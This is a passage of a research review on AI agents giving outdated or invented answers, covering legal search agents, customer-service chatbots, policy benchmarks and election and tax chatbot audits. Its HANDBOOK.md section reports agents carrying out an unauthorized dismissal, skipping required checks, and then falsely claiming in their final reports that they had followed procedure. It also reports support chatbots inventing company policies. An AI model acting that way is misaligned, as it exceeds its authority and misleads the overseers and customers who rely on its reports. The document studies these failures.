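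Outdated evidence appears in at least two DEFT classes. One agent had to review research on genes that move between species, focusing on 2016 to 2025, but most of its sources were from 2015 or earlier. This counted as gathering too little information. Another agent estimated how often metro trains need a certain part replaced. It used a figure for high-speed trains from a 2017 report even though it had found a 2023 paper on metro trains. This counted as poor handling of information, a class that also covers mistakes unrelated to time.

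In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six research agents on 100 questions that tend to provoke errors. They split each agent's work into individual claims and looked for support in the pages the agent had retrieved. Between 10% and 15% of claims had no support, and another 7% to 21% were supported only by a source other than the one cited. Even if only 10% of claims lack support, a report with 20 independent claims has an 88% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, which helps explain why LexAgentHallu's frequencies are so high.

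This method can't detect an outdated answer that comes from an old page. If an agent copies "30 days" from an old leaflet, it passes because the leaflet supports the claim. If the agent gives the correct answer, 14 days, from memory without finding a page that confirms it, the claim counts as fabricated.

Zhan and colleagues also altered 25 questions so that no correct answer existed. Salesforce's agent rightly declined to answer 80% of them, but it answered none of 25 comparable questions that had an answer. OpenAI's agent got 28% of each kind right. An agent may therefore rarely invent answers only because it declines nearly every question.

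### An agent that searches by date

An agent can't rely on a date filter if it leaves the date out of its query. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Time Travel?* that search agents rarely include a date, and they trained an agent called LegalSearch-R1 to do so.

The researchers first asked models to recite provisions of Chinese law as they stood in different years. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022 and worse on earlier and later ones. The researchers attribute this to the models' training cutoffs, but several of the models came out in 2025, so their cutoffs were probably later than 2022. A better explanation is a shortage of text about the newest versions, as in the study of effective cutoffs.

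One test question shows how LegalSearch-R1 works. A couple made a notarized will in 2002 and a conflicting audio-recorded will in 2004, the year they both died. Under the Succession Law then in force, a recording couldn't override a notarized will, but under the Civil Code the latest will prevails.

1. The agent writes a plan, which includes finding the law as it stood in 2004.
2. It searches the web and learns that the rule changed in 2021.
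3. It sends the query "2004 notarized will" to a collection of 16 statutes in all their historical versions.
4. A second language model extracts the date, any article numbers and the keywords from the query.
5. A temporal filter keeps the provisions in force at that time.
6. Three searches rank those provisions, one by exact keywords, one by similarity of meaning and one by BM25, a standard formula for scoring word matches.
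7. The agent reads the best results and answers, or searches again.

The program combines the three rankings into one score:

score = 3 ÷ (60 + keyword rank) + 2 ÷ (60 + meaning rank) + 1 ÷ (60 + BM25 rank)

Exact keywords therefore count as much as the other two searches together, which helps when a query names a particular article.

The agent correctly chose the notarized will. According to the paper, the filter returned the old law rather than the Civil Code, but the published log shows articles of the Code among the results. The agent apparently received both versions and picked the right one.

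The filter is also coarse when a query gives only a year. It treats "2017" as January to December and keeps every version in force at any point that year. In the German blood-sample case, where the law changed in August 2017, it would return both the old and the new text.

### How the training rewards a dated query

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 3,584 questions from seven legal tasks. About 59% of the questions mention a year. Six tasks came from existing benchmarks. For the seventh, law students collected provisions that had changed substantially between 2000 and 2025, and the agent has to recite a provision as it stood on a given date.

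A run earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong or in the wrong format. A recitation counts as correct if it scores at least 0.95 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the text matches in the same order. The reward doesn't depend on the search queries, so the agent has to learn on its own that including dates in them helps.

It does so by comparing attempts. The training method, GRPO, has the agent try each question eight times and calculates how far each attempt was above or below the group:

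advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If the two attempts succeeded because their queries included "2004", the agent becomes more likely to include a date in later queries.

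The researchers add a small bonus at points where the model is unsure what to write, such as when it plans a search, which should help it learn those decisions faster. The bonus is at most half the size of the advantage, so it can't turn a penalty into a reward.

### Better recitation, smaller gains elsewhere

The table compares LegalSearch-R1 with the model it started from, with DeepPlanner (the best of the other search agents) and with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model that had no tools in this test. All scores are out of 100.

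| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | DeepPlanner | DeepSeek-V3.2 | LegalSearch-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting a provision as of a date | 36.4 | 54.0 | 63.3 | 96.7 |
| Predicting the applicable article | 68.8 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 87.5 |
| Predicting the criminal charge | 40.6 | 36.7 | 43.8 | 62.5 |
| Legal knowledge | 35.9 | 39.8 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| Case analysis | 31.3 | 35.2 | 50.0 | 46.1 |
| Legal consultation | 14.8 | 20.3 | 43.0 | 35.2 |
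| Predicting the prison term | 9.4 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Average | 33.9 | 39.2 | 50.6 | 55.9 |

Recitation accounts for most of LegalSearch-R1's lead over DeepSeek. Without that task, LegalSearch-R1 averages 49.1 and DeepSeek 48.4. Recitation is close to a simple lookup because the question gives the date and article number. LegalSearch-R1 also had the text in its collection, while DeepSeek had to reproduce it from training. LegalSearch-R1's recitation score of 96.7 shows that the search tool can retrieve the right version when given those details, but not that the agent can work out from a set of facts which version applies. Models without tools often failed at that step on the Chinese Civil Code.

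The lead over DeepPlanner is more convincing. Even without recitation, LegalSearch-R1 averages 12 points more, and Fan and colleagues trained DeepPlanner on the same data from the same starting model. On six sets of professional exam questions not used in training, LegalSearch-R1 scored 63.7, compared with 53.9 for DeepPlanner and 66.4 for DeepSeek. The researchers added the exam year to many of these questions, but the answers don't necessarily depend on it.

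The abstract also reports improvements of 57.7% to 80.3% in "temporal consistency". The paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated these figures.

### Training or the tool?

LegalSearch-R1 learned to include dates in its searches. On the seven tasks, it wrote 502 queries with an explicit date, while the other search agents wrote between 97 and 227. Since 527 of the test questions mention a year, at least 25 of them got no dated query.

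Fan and colleagues attribute this difference entirely to reinforcement learning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they also trained the other agents on the same questions. A more likely cause is the combination of training and a tool that responds to dates. An agent with only web search gains little from adding "2004" to a query, since the results may still be about current law. With the dated collection, adding the year can change a wrong answer into a right one, so training can reinforce doing it.

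When the researchers removed the statute collection to measure its effect, the average training reward leveled off at 0.469 instead of 0.561. The recitation task alone could account for this difference. It makes up a seventh of the training questions, so if the collection raised the success rate on that task by 64 percentage points and had no effect on the other six tasks, the average would rise by the same 0.09.

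The researchers didn't report testing the untrained model with the dated collection, so it is unclear how much the training itself adds. The German systems, which applied their date filter automatically, suggest that a simpler design might achieve much of the benefit. A trained agent could still do better on questions with several relevant dates, because it can run a separate search for each.

### Errors that remain

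The paper doesn't sort LegalSearch-R1's remaining mistakes by cause, but the agent's weaker scores suggest where they are. Its predictions of prison terms barely improved, although nearly all of those questions mention a year. An answer counts only if it matches the court's sentence exactly, and the right version of the Criminal Law still allows a wide range of sentences. The agent also did poorly on legal consultation, where people describe their problems in their own words. Its collection contains statutes but no court decisions, so it has to find decisions on the web.

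Rewarding only the final answer may also encourage the problem that Zhou and colleagues found. On a multiple-choice question, an agent that reads a repealed article and happens to pick the right letter earns the same reward as one that found the governing version. Fan and colleagues avoid this in one task, legal consultation, where the agent earns the reward only if an LLM judge accepts both its answer and the law it relies on. Applying that condition to the other tasks would require a reference for each question's correct legal basis, including the version in force at the time.

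## Customer-service agents: invented policies and revised policies

A company writes its own policies, so customers have little reason to doubt what its support agent tells them about refunds or accounts. In two well-known incidents, an automated agent described a policy that the company didn't have. As far as the public record shows, neither company had changed its rules beforehand.

### A refund and a login limit

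On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that customers who had already traveled could claim one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow claims after the trip.

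Moffatt booked flights there and back for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in fares and the rest for interest and fees.

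Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what a chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another.

The Air Canada case is better evidence of who has to pay for a chatbot's wrong answer than of why chatbots give wrong answers. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of program the chatbot was, so it may have been a language model or a set of fixed replies. The 90-day rule could be an invention, a drafting mistake or a leftover from an older policy.

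In April 2025, Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, began logging some users out when they switched between machines. One of them wrote to support and received an email from "Sam" that described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", eWeek reported. Sam was an AI system, and Cursor had no such policy. Co-founder Michael Truell corrected the claim on Reddit, but some users had reportedly already cancelled their subscriptions. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, Truell blamed the logouts on a bug in how Cursor handled sessions. The company refunded the user and began labeling AI replies.

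Access to every Cursor policy would not have given Sam the answer, because the user was asking about a bug. The agent needed to detect that no company policy explained the logouts and pass the question to a person.

### What courts have held since

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on a similar invention, in a judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The beauty clinic Aesthetify's chatbot had told a user that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked again in different words, it gave the directors two other specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. Both men are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training.

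Aesthetify told the court that the chatbot worked only from the clinic's own web pages and lists of common questions. The plaintiff didn't accept this, but both sides agreed that those texts contained no false claim about the directors, so accurate source documents evidently didn't prevent the error. The texts did mention that some of the clinic's other doctors were specialists, and the chatbot may have applied that title to the directors.

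The court held the company responsible. It treated the chatbot as a technical tool under the clinic's control, and noted that the clinic had easily stopped the false answers once it received a complaint. It also rejected the argument that users know chatbots make mistakes. The judges wrote that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot otherwise. They did not decide whether a company is liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question, and allowed a further appeal.

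In a case about Google's search summaries, a Munich court likewise rejected the argument that users can check for themselves (Schneier and Sanders, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable decision in the United States, but a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

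None of these cases involved a policy the company had since revised. The reasoning in the Canadian and Hamm rulings would probably cover such a case, since it depends on whether the company's statement was misleading, not on how the software produced it.

### When the written policy is wrong

An agent with a written policy can still give wrong answers if the text doesn't match what the company wants. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) calls the text the "specified policy" and what the company wants the "required policy". The "policy gap" is every combination of a situation and an action on which the two differ.

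Suppose an airline wants to pay $50 to every eligible passenger whose flight was late, but its written policy offers the money only to those who complain about the delay "and want to change or cancel" their booking. If the agent refuses to pay an eligible passenger who complains and wants to cancel, it has broken the written policy, which the researchers call an execution failure. If it refuses to pay one who wants to keep the booking, it has followed the policy but failed to do what the airline wants. The researchers call this an alignment failure, and training the agent to follow instructions more closely won't fix it.

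They found three classes of gap:

| Class | Written policy | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Travel insurance gives a full refund for cancellations due to health or weather | A refund for other reasons too, such as a work conflict |
| Under-specified exception | Customers can exchange an item only for a different option of the same product | An identical replacement if the item arrived broken |
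| Logical contradiction | Passengers get $50 for a delay if they want to change or cancel | $50 whether or not they want to change anything |

The insurance rule is clearer than the word "ambiguous" suggests. Health and weather don't include a work conflict, so the company wants a different rule from the one it wrote down. An agent given this rule is much like one given last year's policy, because the text is clear but no longer correct.

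### Learning the policy from corrections

The researchers built their test from tau-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow a written policy. They found ten tasks in which the expected answer contradicts the policy text, and treated that answer as what the company really wanted. For each task they wrote three "sister tasks": a simpler one, one with a different customer or booking, and a more complicated one. The 30 sister tasks cover only four gaps between the written policy and the company's wishes, three at the airline and one at the shop.

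PolicyBank is a memory that an agent consults and a second model revises:

1. Before the first customer, a model turns the policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools into short entries. Each covers one thing a tool can do, such as cancelling an insured booking.
2. The agent looks up the relevant entries whenever the conversation turns to something new.
3. Afterwards, a developer marks the result as a pass or a fail and explains what should have happened.
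4. The second model, called the Policy Agent, compares the conversation with this feedback. It then adds an entry, revises one or changes nothing.

An entry sets out when it applies, what to check first, who is eligible, what to do and what the system has learned. After a mistake over the $50, the revised entry might require the agent to confirm the delay, check the passenger's membership or insurance, and offer the money without asking about changes to the booking.

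A correction can also go too far. When a developer objected that the agent had refused an insured customer, the Policy Agent broadened the insurance entry so much that the agent later approved a cancellation it should have refused. The next correction limited the entry to unforeseen reasons. It is hard to judge whether that limit was right, because according to the paper's appendix, the true rule covers any reason the customer states.

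The next table shows success on the sister tasks. Each cell gives the average success rate, followed by the chance of succeeding in all four attempts. The agent without a memory had the written policy in its prompt. ReasoningBank, the strongest of three earlier memory methods, stores general lessons from past tasks.

| Domain | Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
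| Airline | Gemini 3 Pro | 1%, 0% | 23%, 10% | 74%, 48% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 30%, 9% | 45%, 16% | 72%, 40% |
| Shop | Gemini 3 Pro | 31%, 0% | 64%, 24% | 83%, 55% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47%, 22% | 45%, 28% | 78%, 67% |

PolicyBank did best in every row and raised average success on the original tasks by two to seven points. Of the three earlier memory methods, only two had the near-zero success described in the abstract, and only with Gemini in the airline setting.

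Gemini did much worse without the explanations. When the developer told it only whether it had passed or failed at the airline, it succeeded 31% of the time on average and almost never succeeded in all four attempts. When the researchers supplied their own corrected wording of the policy, it succeeded 90% of the time on average and 87% of the time in all four attempts. The headline claim that PolicyBank closes up to 82% of the gap to this human standard uses average success: (74 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1). Measured by success in all four attempts, it closes 55%.

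A company that has already worked out the explanation could therefore add a sentence to its policy and get more consistent results. Choi and colleagues reasonably answer that the hard part is finding the faulty clause in a long document, but a test with four gaps can't show how well their system does that.

The Policy Agent's instructions also included strong hints. They describe a case where insurance should cover more than the listed reasons, and warn that "if the user wants" may not be a condition. These are two of the three airline gaps and account for 18 of the 21 airline sister tasks. The hints can't explain the whole gain, since results were poor with only pass-or-fail feedback, but a company's real gaps may not resemble the examples in the prompt.

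The test also does not show how well the memory would handle a rule change that takes effect on a particular date. Each group of sister tasks came immediately after the task whose correction it needed, and the memory entries have no field for the dates when a rule applies. If an airline tightened its refund terms in March, revising the entry would overwrite the terms that still governed tickets sold in February. The agent would then apply the new terms to those older tickets, the same kind of mistake as applying the new 14-day limit to Ben's 2024 decision.

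Teaching an agent to look past the text of a policy is also risky. An agent could mistake Air Canada's refusal to consider requests after travel for a missing exception for grieving customers. If it filled this supposed gap by itself, it would make the same false promise as the chatbot. PolicyBank relies on feedback from a trusted developer, and letting it learn from customers' complaints would be much riskier.

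### Breaking a rule that is in the handbook

Even a complete and current policy helps only if the agent follows it. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 65 office tasks in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. The agent gets a short request, such as dealing with the day's unread emails, along with the company's files, email, chat and other services. A handbook of 20 to 124 pages determines what it may do.

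The researchers started from ten handbooks and changed the decisive details for each task, such as who can approve a dismissal or how long a lab result stays valid. An agent that remembers another version will therefore get those details wrong. Programs check the final state of the files and services against 824 criteria, about 13 per task. Of these, 232 test for actions the agent shouldn't have taken, such as sending an unauthorized email. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

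| Model, at its best setting (July 2026) | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% |

An agent can get most of the work right and still score low, because a run passes only if it meets every criterion. An agent with a 92.5% chance of meeting each of 13 independent criteria would pass only 36% of runs. When the researchers allowed one missed criterion per run, Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 21.9% to about 46%. But the missed criterion was often an important control, such as an approval or a hold.

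After reading the records of failed runs, Panavas and colleagues describe four patterns.

**A request overrides the rule.** One handbook allowed only two named people to authorize a dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee the same day. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every run the researchers examined, revoking the employee's access and announcing the departure to colleagues. In one run it searched for an authorization from the two people, found none and went ahead.

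**The agent makes a check and acts against the result.** A finance handbook required a manager's approval for certain items over $5,000. A junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the approval, then confused the analyst with the finance controller in its reasoning and cleared the item. The researchers describe the check as "ignored", but the agent seems to have misread the result.

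**The agent skips the check.** A pharmacy's handbook required lab results no more than six months old. The result on file was one day too old, and its date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file.

Gemini stated in its final report that it had processed the case "strictly according to" the procedure, even though it had not. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended with a similar assurance, often citing sections it had broken.

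The paper doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, and the patterns overlap, since GPT-5.5 also made a check and then acted against the result. The researchers suggest that a handbook has less influence as the agent takes more steps. They may be right, but they didn't test this, for example by repeating the relevant rule just before the agent acted.

### Finding out which fault occurred

A customer who receives a wrong answer can't tell whether the agent lacked the rule, had an old version or ignored the current one. The company can find out from the record of what the agent read and did, but not from the agent's own summary.

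| What went wrong | What the record shows | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never received the rule | Nothing it read settles the question | Add the rule, and have the agent pass on questions that no rule covers |
| It received an old version | It followed a passage that the company has since changed | Replace the passage and any stored notes based on it |
| It received the current rule and broke it | The right passage is there, and the action contradicts it | Block the action with a check outside the model |

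Rule changes don't always appear in the official handbook. In one HANDBOOK.md task, the author of a university's procedures had amended them by email, and the agent was asked to follow the email where the two conflicted. An agent that read only the official document would schedule exit interviews under the old rules. Two other tasks include a superseded copy of the handbook among the files. HANDBOOK.md doesn't report separate results for these tasks, so it isn't clear how often agents used the wrong version.

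The wrong repair can make matters worse. Panavas and colleagues recommend turning important rules into programs that block forbidden actions, which would have stopped the unauthorized dismissal. But Choi and colleagues point out that such a program also enforces a faulty policy. If the text still ties the $50 to a change of booking, the program will block the payment every time, even when the agent would have made it.

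Aesthetify used a cruder version of the same idea. The company told the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question included the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from its replies. This stopped the chatbot from falsely calling the directors specialists, but also from using the word for doctors who had earned the title.

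## Tax and election questions put to public chatbots

Millions of people now ask chatbots about tax rules, which change every year, and voting rules, which often change between elections. Auditors, journalists and research groups have tested some of these chatbots and found clear examples of outdated answers, but most of their reports don't count such answers separately from other errors.

### A tax chatbot that follows a script

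The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, counted 25 million sessions with its chatbots and voice bots in the 2025 filing season, according to The Washington Times (2026). One of the chatbots serves people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, an independent auditor, reviewed that chatbot in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

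Users of this chatbot click through menus or type a keyword, and the program shows a reply that staff wrote in advance. It isn't a language model, and IRS officials told the auditors that it uses no generative AI. *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?*, a page from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the office that represents taxpayers within the IRS, also describes the agency's chatbots as giving predefined answers.

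In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot, from the opening menu to the closing survey. They found 29 replies that could be improved, which they report as 14%. They also typed 53 keywords, and for 44 of them (83%) the chatbot either didn't recognize the term or gave too little information.

Neither figure is a rate of false answers. Some replies had broken links, and one offered a form without instructions. Typing "Debit Card" only brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced computer code. The 14% isn't the share of replies with a fault either, because a path can contain several replies. TIGTA doesn't count outdated answers or give an example of one.

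The IRS agreed with all nine recommendations in the audit. It said it had fixed the broken links and thin answers and had asked its supplier to add keyword search to the Spanish version, which had only menus. TIGTA (2026) lists the recommendation covering these repairs as open.

A scripted chatbot will repeat an outdated rule until someone edits the reply, though it can't invent rules. The IRS was unlikely to learn of outdated replies from users. Its chatbot asked them whether the information had helped and thanked them for feedback that would "help improve our service", but officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses.

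### Language models on a year of new tax rules

Some tax software companies offer assistants that use language models. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the Washington Post asked two of these assistants 16 complex questions in 2024, and up to half of the first answers were inaccurate or irrelevant. That figure combines several kinds of error, and the products have changed since.

The personal finance site NerdWallet tested general chatbots for the 2026 filing season. Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes how three employees each asked ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity the same seven questions, producing 63 transcripts. Three questions came from an IRS practice quiz for tax professionals. The other four were open requests for advice, and the testers played fictional taxpayers who gave their details only when the chatbot asked.

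All three chatbots nearly aced the quiz. The open questions produced more errors:

| What a chatbot told the tester | Is it an outdated answer? |
|---|---|
| A new Tesla still qualifies for the electric-car credit | Yes, the credit has ended |
| $10,000 of overtime pay isn't deductible | Probably, because the deduction was new |
| A standard deduction that was wrong by nearly $3,000 | Unclear, since the article doesn't give the figure |
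| File in a state where the taxpayer has no need to | No, the chatbot got the taxpayer's details wrong |

The classification in the second column is an interpretation, because NerdWallet didn't sort the errors this way. It graded answers on whether the facts were correct and how serious the consequences could be, so an expired credit and an invented one would get the same mark. The article gives no overall error rate.

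A chatbot can also apply a current rule at the wrong time of year. A NerdWallet writer asked one how to reduce taxable income between New Year and the filing deadline. It suggested selling investments at a loss, but a sale in February can't reduce the previous year's tax.

Woock expects tax software or an accountant to catch most of these errors before anyone files. That seems right for the standard deduction, which the software fills in automatically. Software or an accountant offers less protection to someone who buys a car because a chatbot said they would get a credit, since the purchase comes months before the tax return.

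### 2,400 answers about voting

The most useful test for separating answers based on old rules from other errors comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models, with web search switched on, about voting in ten US states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026).

Each state had 15 ordinary questions, such as when to post a ballot, and five leading questions built on false or misleading claims. The researchers asked everything once in English and once in Spanish, which makes 6 × 10 × 20 × 2 = 2,400 answers. For the ordinary questions, they first wrote full reference answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible errors, and seven analysts put each answer into one of four classes:

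- **Accurate:** current, specific and complete.
- **Incomplete:** correct at its core, but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.
- **Outdated:** presents an earlier election's dates or a recently changed law as current.
- **Inaccurate:** wrong for some other reason, for example because it invents a requirement or presents a conditional outcome as certain.

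Of the English answers, 71% were accurate, 16% incomplete, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. The inaccurate category includes oversimplified rules as well as invented answers, so these figures don't give the number of invented answers.

The researchers conclude that 12% of the answers could seriously mislead voters, but this figure excludes incomplete answers. By their own definition, an incomplete answer can also cause someone to lose their vote. Some incomplete answers left out only useful extras, so the share that could do harm is probably between 12% and 29%.

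| Model | Accurate in English | Drop in Spanish (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 |

DeepSeek relied on past elections in about 30 of its 150 English answers (20%). If these are the answers the analysts classed as outdated, DeepSeek produced more than half of the outdated English answers. In 36 answers it treated the current election cycle as 2025, which suggests that it did not have the correct year.

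This may be partly because the researchers used the developers' programming interfaces for every model except Muse Spark. These interfaces can lack the hidden instructions that a consumer app adds, which often include the current date. Voters using the apps may therefore have seen different answers, as de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also chose the states partly for recent changes and legal disputes, so the 6% doesn't estimate how often chatbots give outdated voting rules across the country.

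### Old voting rules that several models repeated

Four questions were especially hard. Each received 12 answers, one per model in each language, and between seven and nine of them were outdated or inaccurate. Three of the four involved a recent change in the rules:

| State | Old rule in the answers | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after Election Day to resolve a signature mismatch on a mail ballot | Five calendar days |
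| Pennsylvania | A missing or wrong date on the envelope is enough to reject a mail ballot | A date error alone can't disqualify a valid ballot (2025 court ruling) |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or older can be the witness (since 2024) |

The Arizona error is the most dangerous of the three. In 2026 Election Day fell on Tuesday, 3 November, so five calendar days ended on Sunday the 8th and five business days on Tuesday the 10th. A voter who trusted the old business-day rule and came on Monday the 9th would have been too late. The Minnesota error is milder because people would mostly look for a witness they didn't need, although some might give up.

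Every model except Gemini gave the old Arizona deadline. The researchers suspect that current information was hard to find, because all six models had similar trouble with Arizona, while their scores varied widely in Ohio and North Carolina. That is plausible, but Gemini avoided the error, which suggests that a search could find the new deadline. The change is also awkward to look up because a temporary law overrides the permanent one for the 2024 to 2026 elections only. The old deadline may become correct again after that.

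Some errors in the "inaccurate" class may also come from outdated information. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, when no election was due. Election Day in 2025 was 4 November, so the model may have combined the old day and month with the new year. This would be a blended answer like the one Anna received.

Models did better when asked directly about a rule. Utah mail ballots have a field for four digits of an identity number, but officials can count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked about this field, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four explained the signature check. Voters who don't know about the field can't ask about it, so the broader questions are a better guide to what most people would learn.

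### Less complete answers in Spanish

The chatbots' accuracy was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. Outdated and inaccurate answers together rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish, but about 64% of the drop in accuracy came from answers that left out details. In Spanish, 42% of the answers to "Can I vote by mail?" were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer, so length doesn't explain the difference. Literal translation caused some confusion, for example between polling places and county election offices.

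An earlier test also found a gap between Spanish and English answers. Shortly before the 2024 election, Fortune (2024) reported that more than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. The two tests used different questions and grades, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

When asked leading questions, the models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Fact-checkers have written extensively about claims of past fraud, but a changed deadline may appear on only a few pages. A chatbot's ability to correct conspiracy theories is therefore poor evidence that it will give the current deadline.

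### A larger test and the companies' replies

ISD's report includes no replies from the companies, but some did respond to a later study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which covered seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

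The 13.9% combines outdated answers with all other factual errors, so it can't be compared with ISD's 6%. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. It might have taken them from an earlier election or invented them.

About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The services refused, returned an error or gave a blank reply 32% of the time when asked in Spanish and 14% of the time when asked the same questions in English.

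McQue (2026) covered this study for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, which also described NPR's own test of whether chatbots would recommend candidates. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, while Microsoft and Meta gave general statements, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

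### Official pages from earlier years

Telling a chatbot to rely on government websites may not prevent outdated answers, because those sites contain old rules too. Caroline Bruckner, a tax professor at American University, made this point in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*. The IRS site has to keep information for 2020 as well as 2025, because someone correcting an old return needs the old rules. But if someone asks what they can deduct without mentioning a year, a search may return an older page, and the model may present its deductions as current.

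Bruckner described a risk, and CBS News gives no figure for how often it occurs. The risk is plausible because models in the experiments with planted outdated documents often adopted an old rule from a source that had once been correct.

A model can also give a wrong answer based on a current page. Julie Siegel, a former Treasury official, told CBS News that a model might take the IRS heading "No tax on overtime" to mean that all overtime pay is tax-free, which is wrong. In NerdWallet's test, a chatbot made the opposite mistake, answering that there was no overtime deduction.

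ISD's figures on sources don't show how many errors came from old official pages, because the researchers sorted sources by type rather than date. Government sites made up 60% of the citations in answers to the ordinary questions, but a county's page from 2024 counts the same as one from 2026. The type of source also had no clear link to accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, and government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations but only 38% of Gemini's.

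Answers that cited nothing were much worse. Only a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The researchers think the models had probably not searched in these cases. If so, the answers came from what the models had learned in training, where old rules are most likely to remain.

de la Fuente and colleagues write that many errors trace back to specific sources that somebody could correct, though they don't count them. They advise election offices to look for stale pages, outdated PDFs and material from past elections that is still online. Better official pages will help only if chatbots use them, however. In a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI search, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that the services directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

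An election office can archive most of its old pages because few people will need the 2024 registration deadline again. The IRS can't do the same with its rules for 2020, but it could state on each page which tax years the rule covers and when it ended. That information helped large models most in the tests with outdated documents.

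## Grading answers when the answer key also goes out of date

To count stale answers, researchers need an answer key and a person or program to compare each answer with it. Either can fail when rules change. If the key still gives 30 days for Anna's appeal, the correct answer of 14 days counts as an error and the stale one passes. Hu and colleagues traced most of the errors in their search benchmark's key to facts that had since changed. Unlike the judge in the German statute study, an LLM judge that works without a key has to detect on its own that an answer cites a document no longer in force.

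### Does the judge notice a replaced document?

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this on Requests for Comments (RFCs), the documents that set out technical standards for the internet. They took 48 replacements from the publisher's index, which lists which RFC replaced which and when, so nobody had to label the cases by hand. For example, RFC 6312, on IPv6 internet addresses in mobile networks, appeared in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title.

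Each question asks which document covers a subject on a given date, and the judge reviews an answer that names one document. Only the first of these four kinds of answer is wrong:

| Kind of answer | Example | Judge that would get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Cites RFC 6312 for October 2026 | One that misses the replacement |
| Control | Cites RFC 6342 for October 2026 | One that objects to everything |
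| Date control | Cites RFC 6312 for a date before RFC 6342 existed | One that objects to old documents whatever the date |
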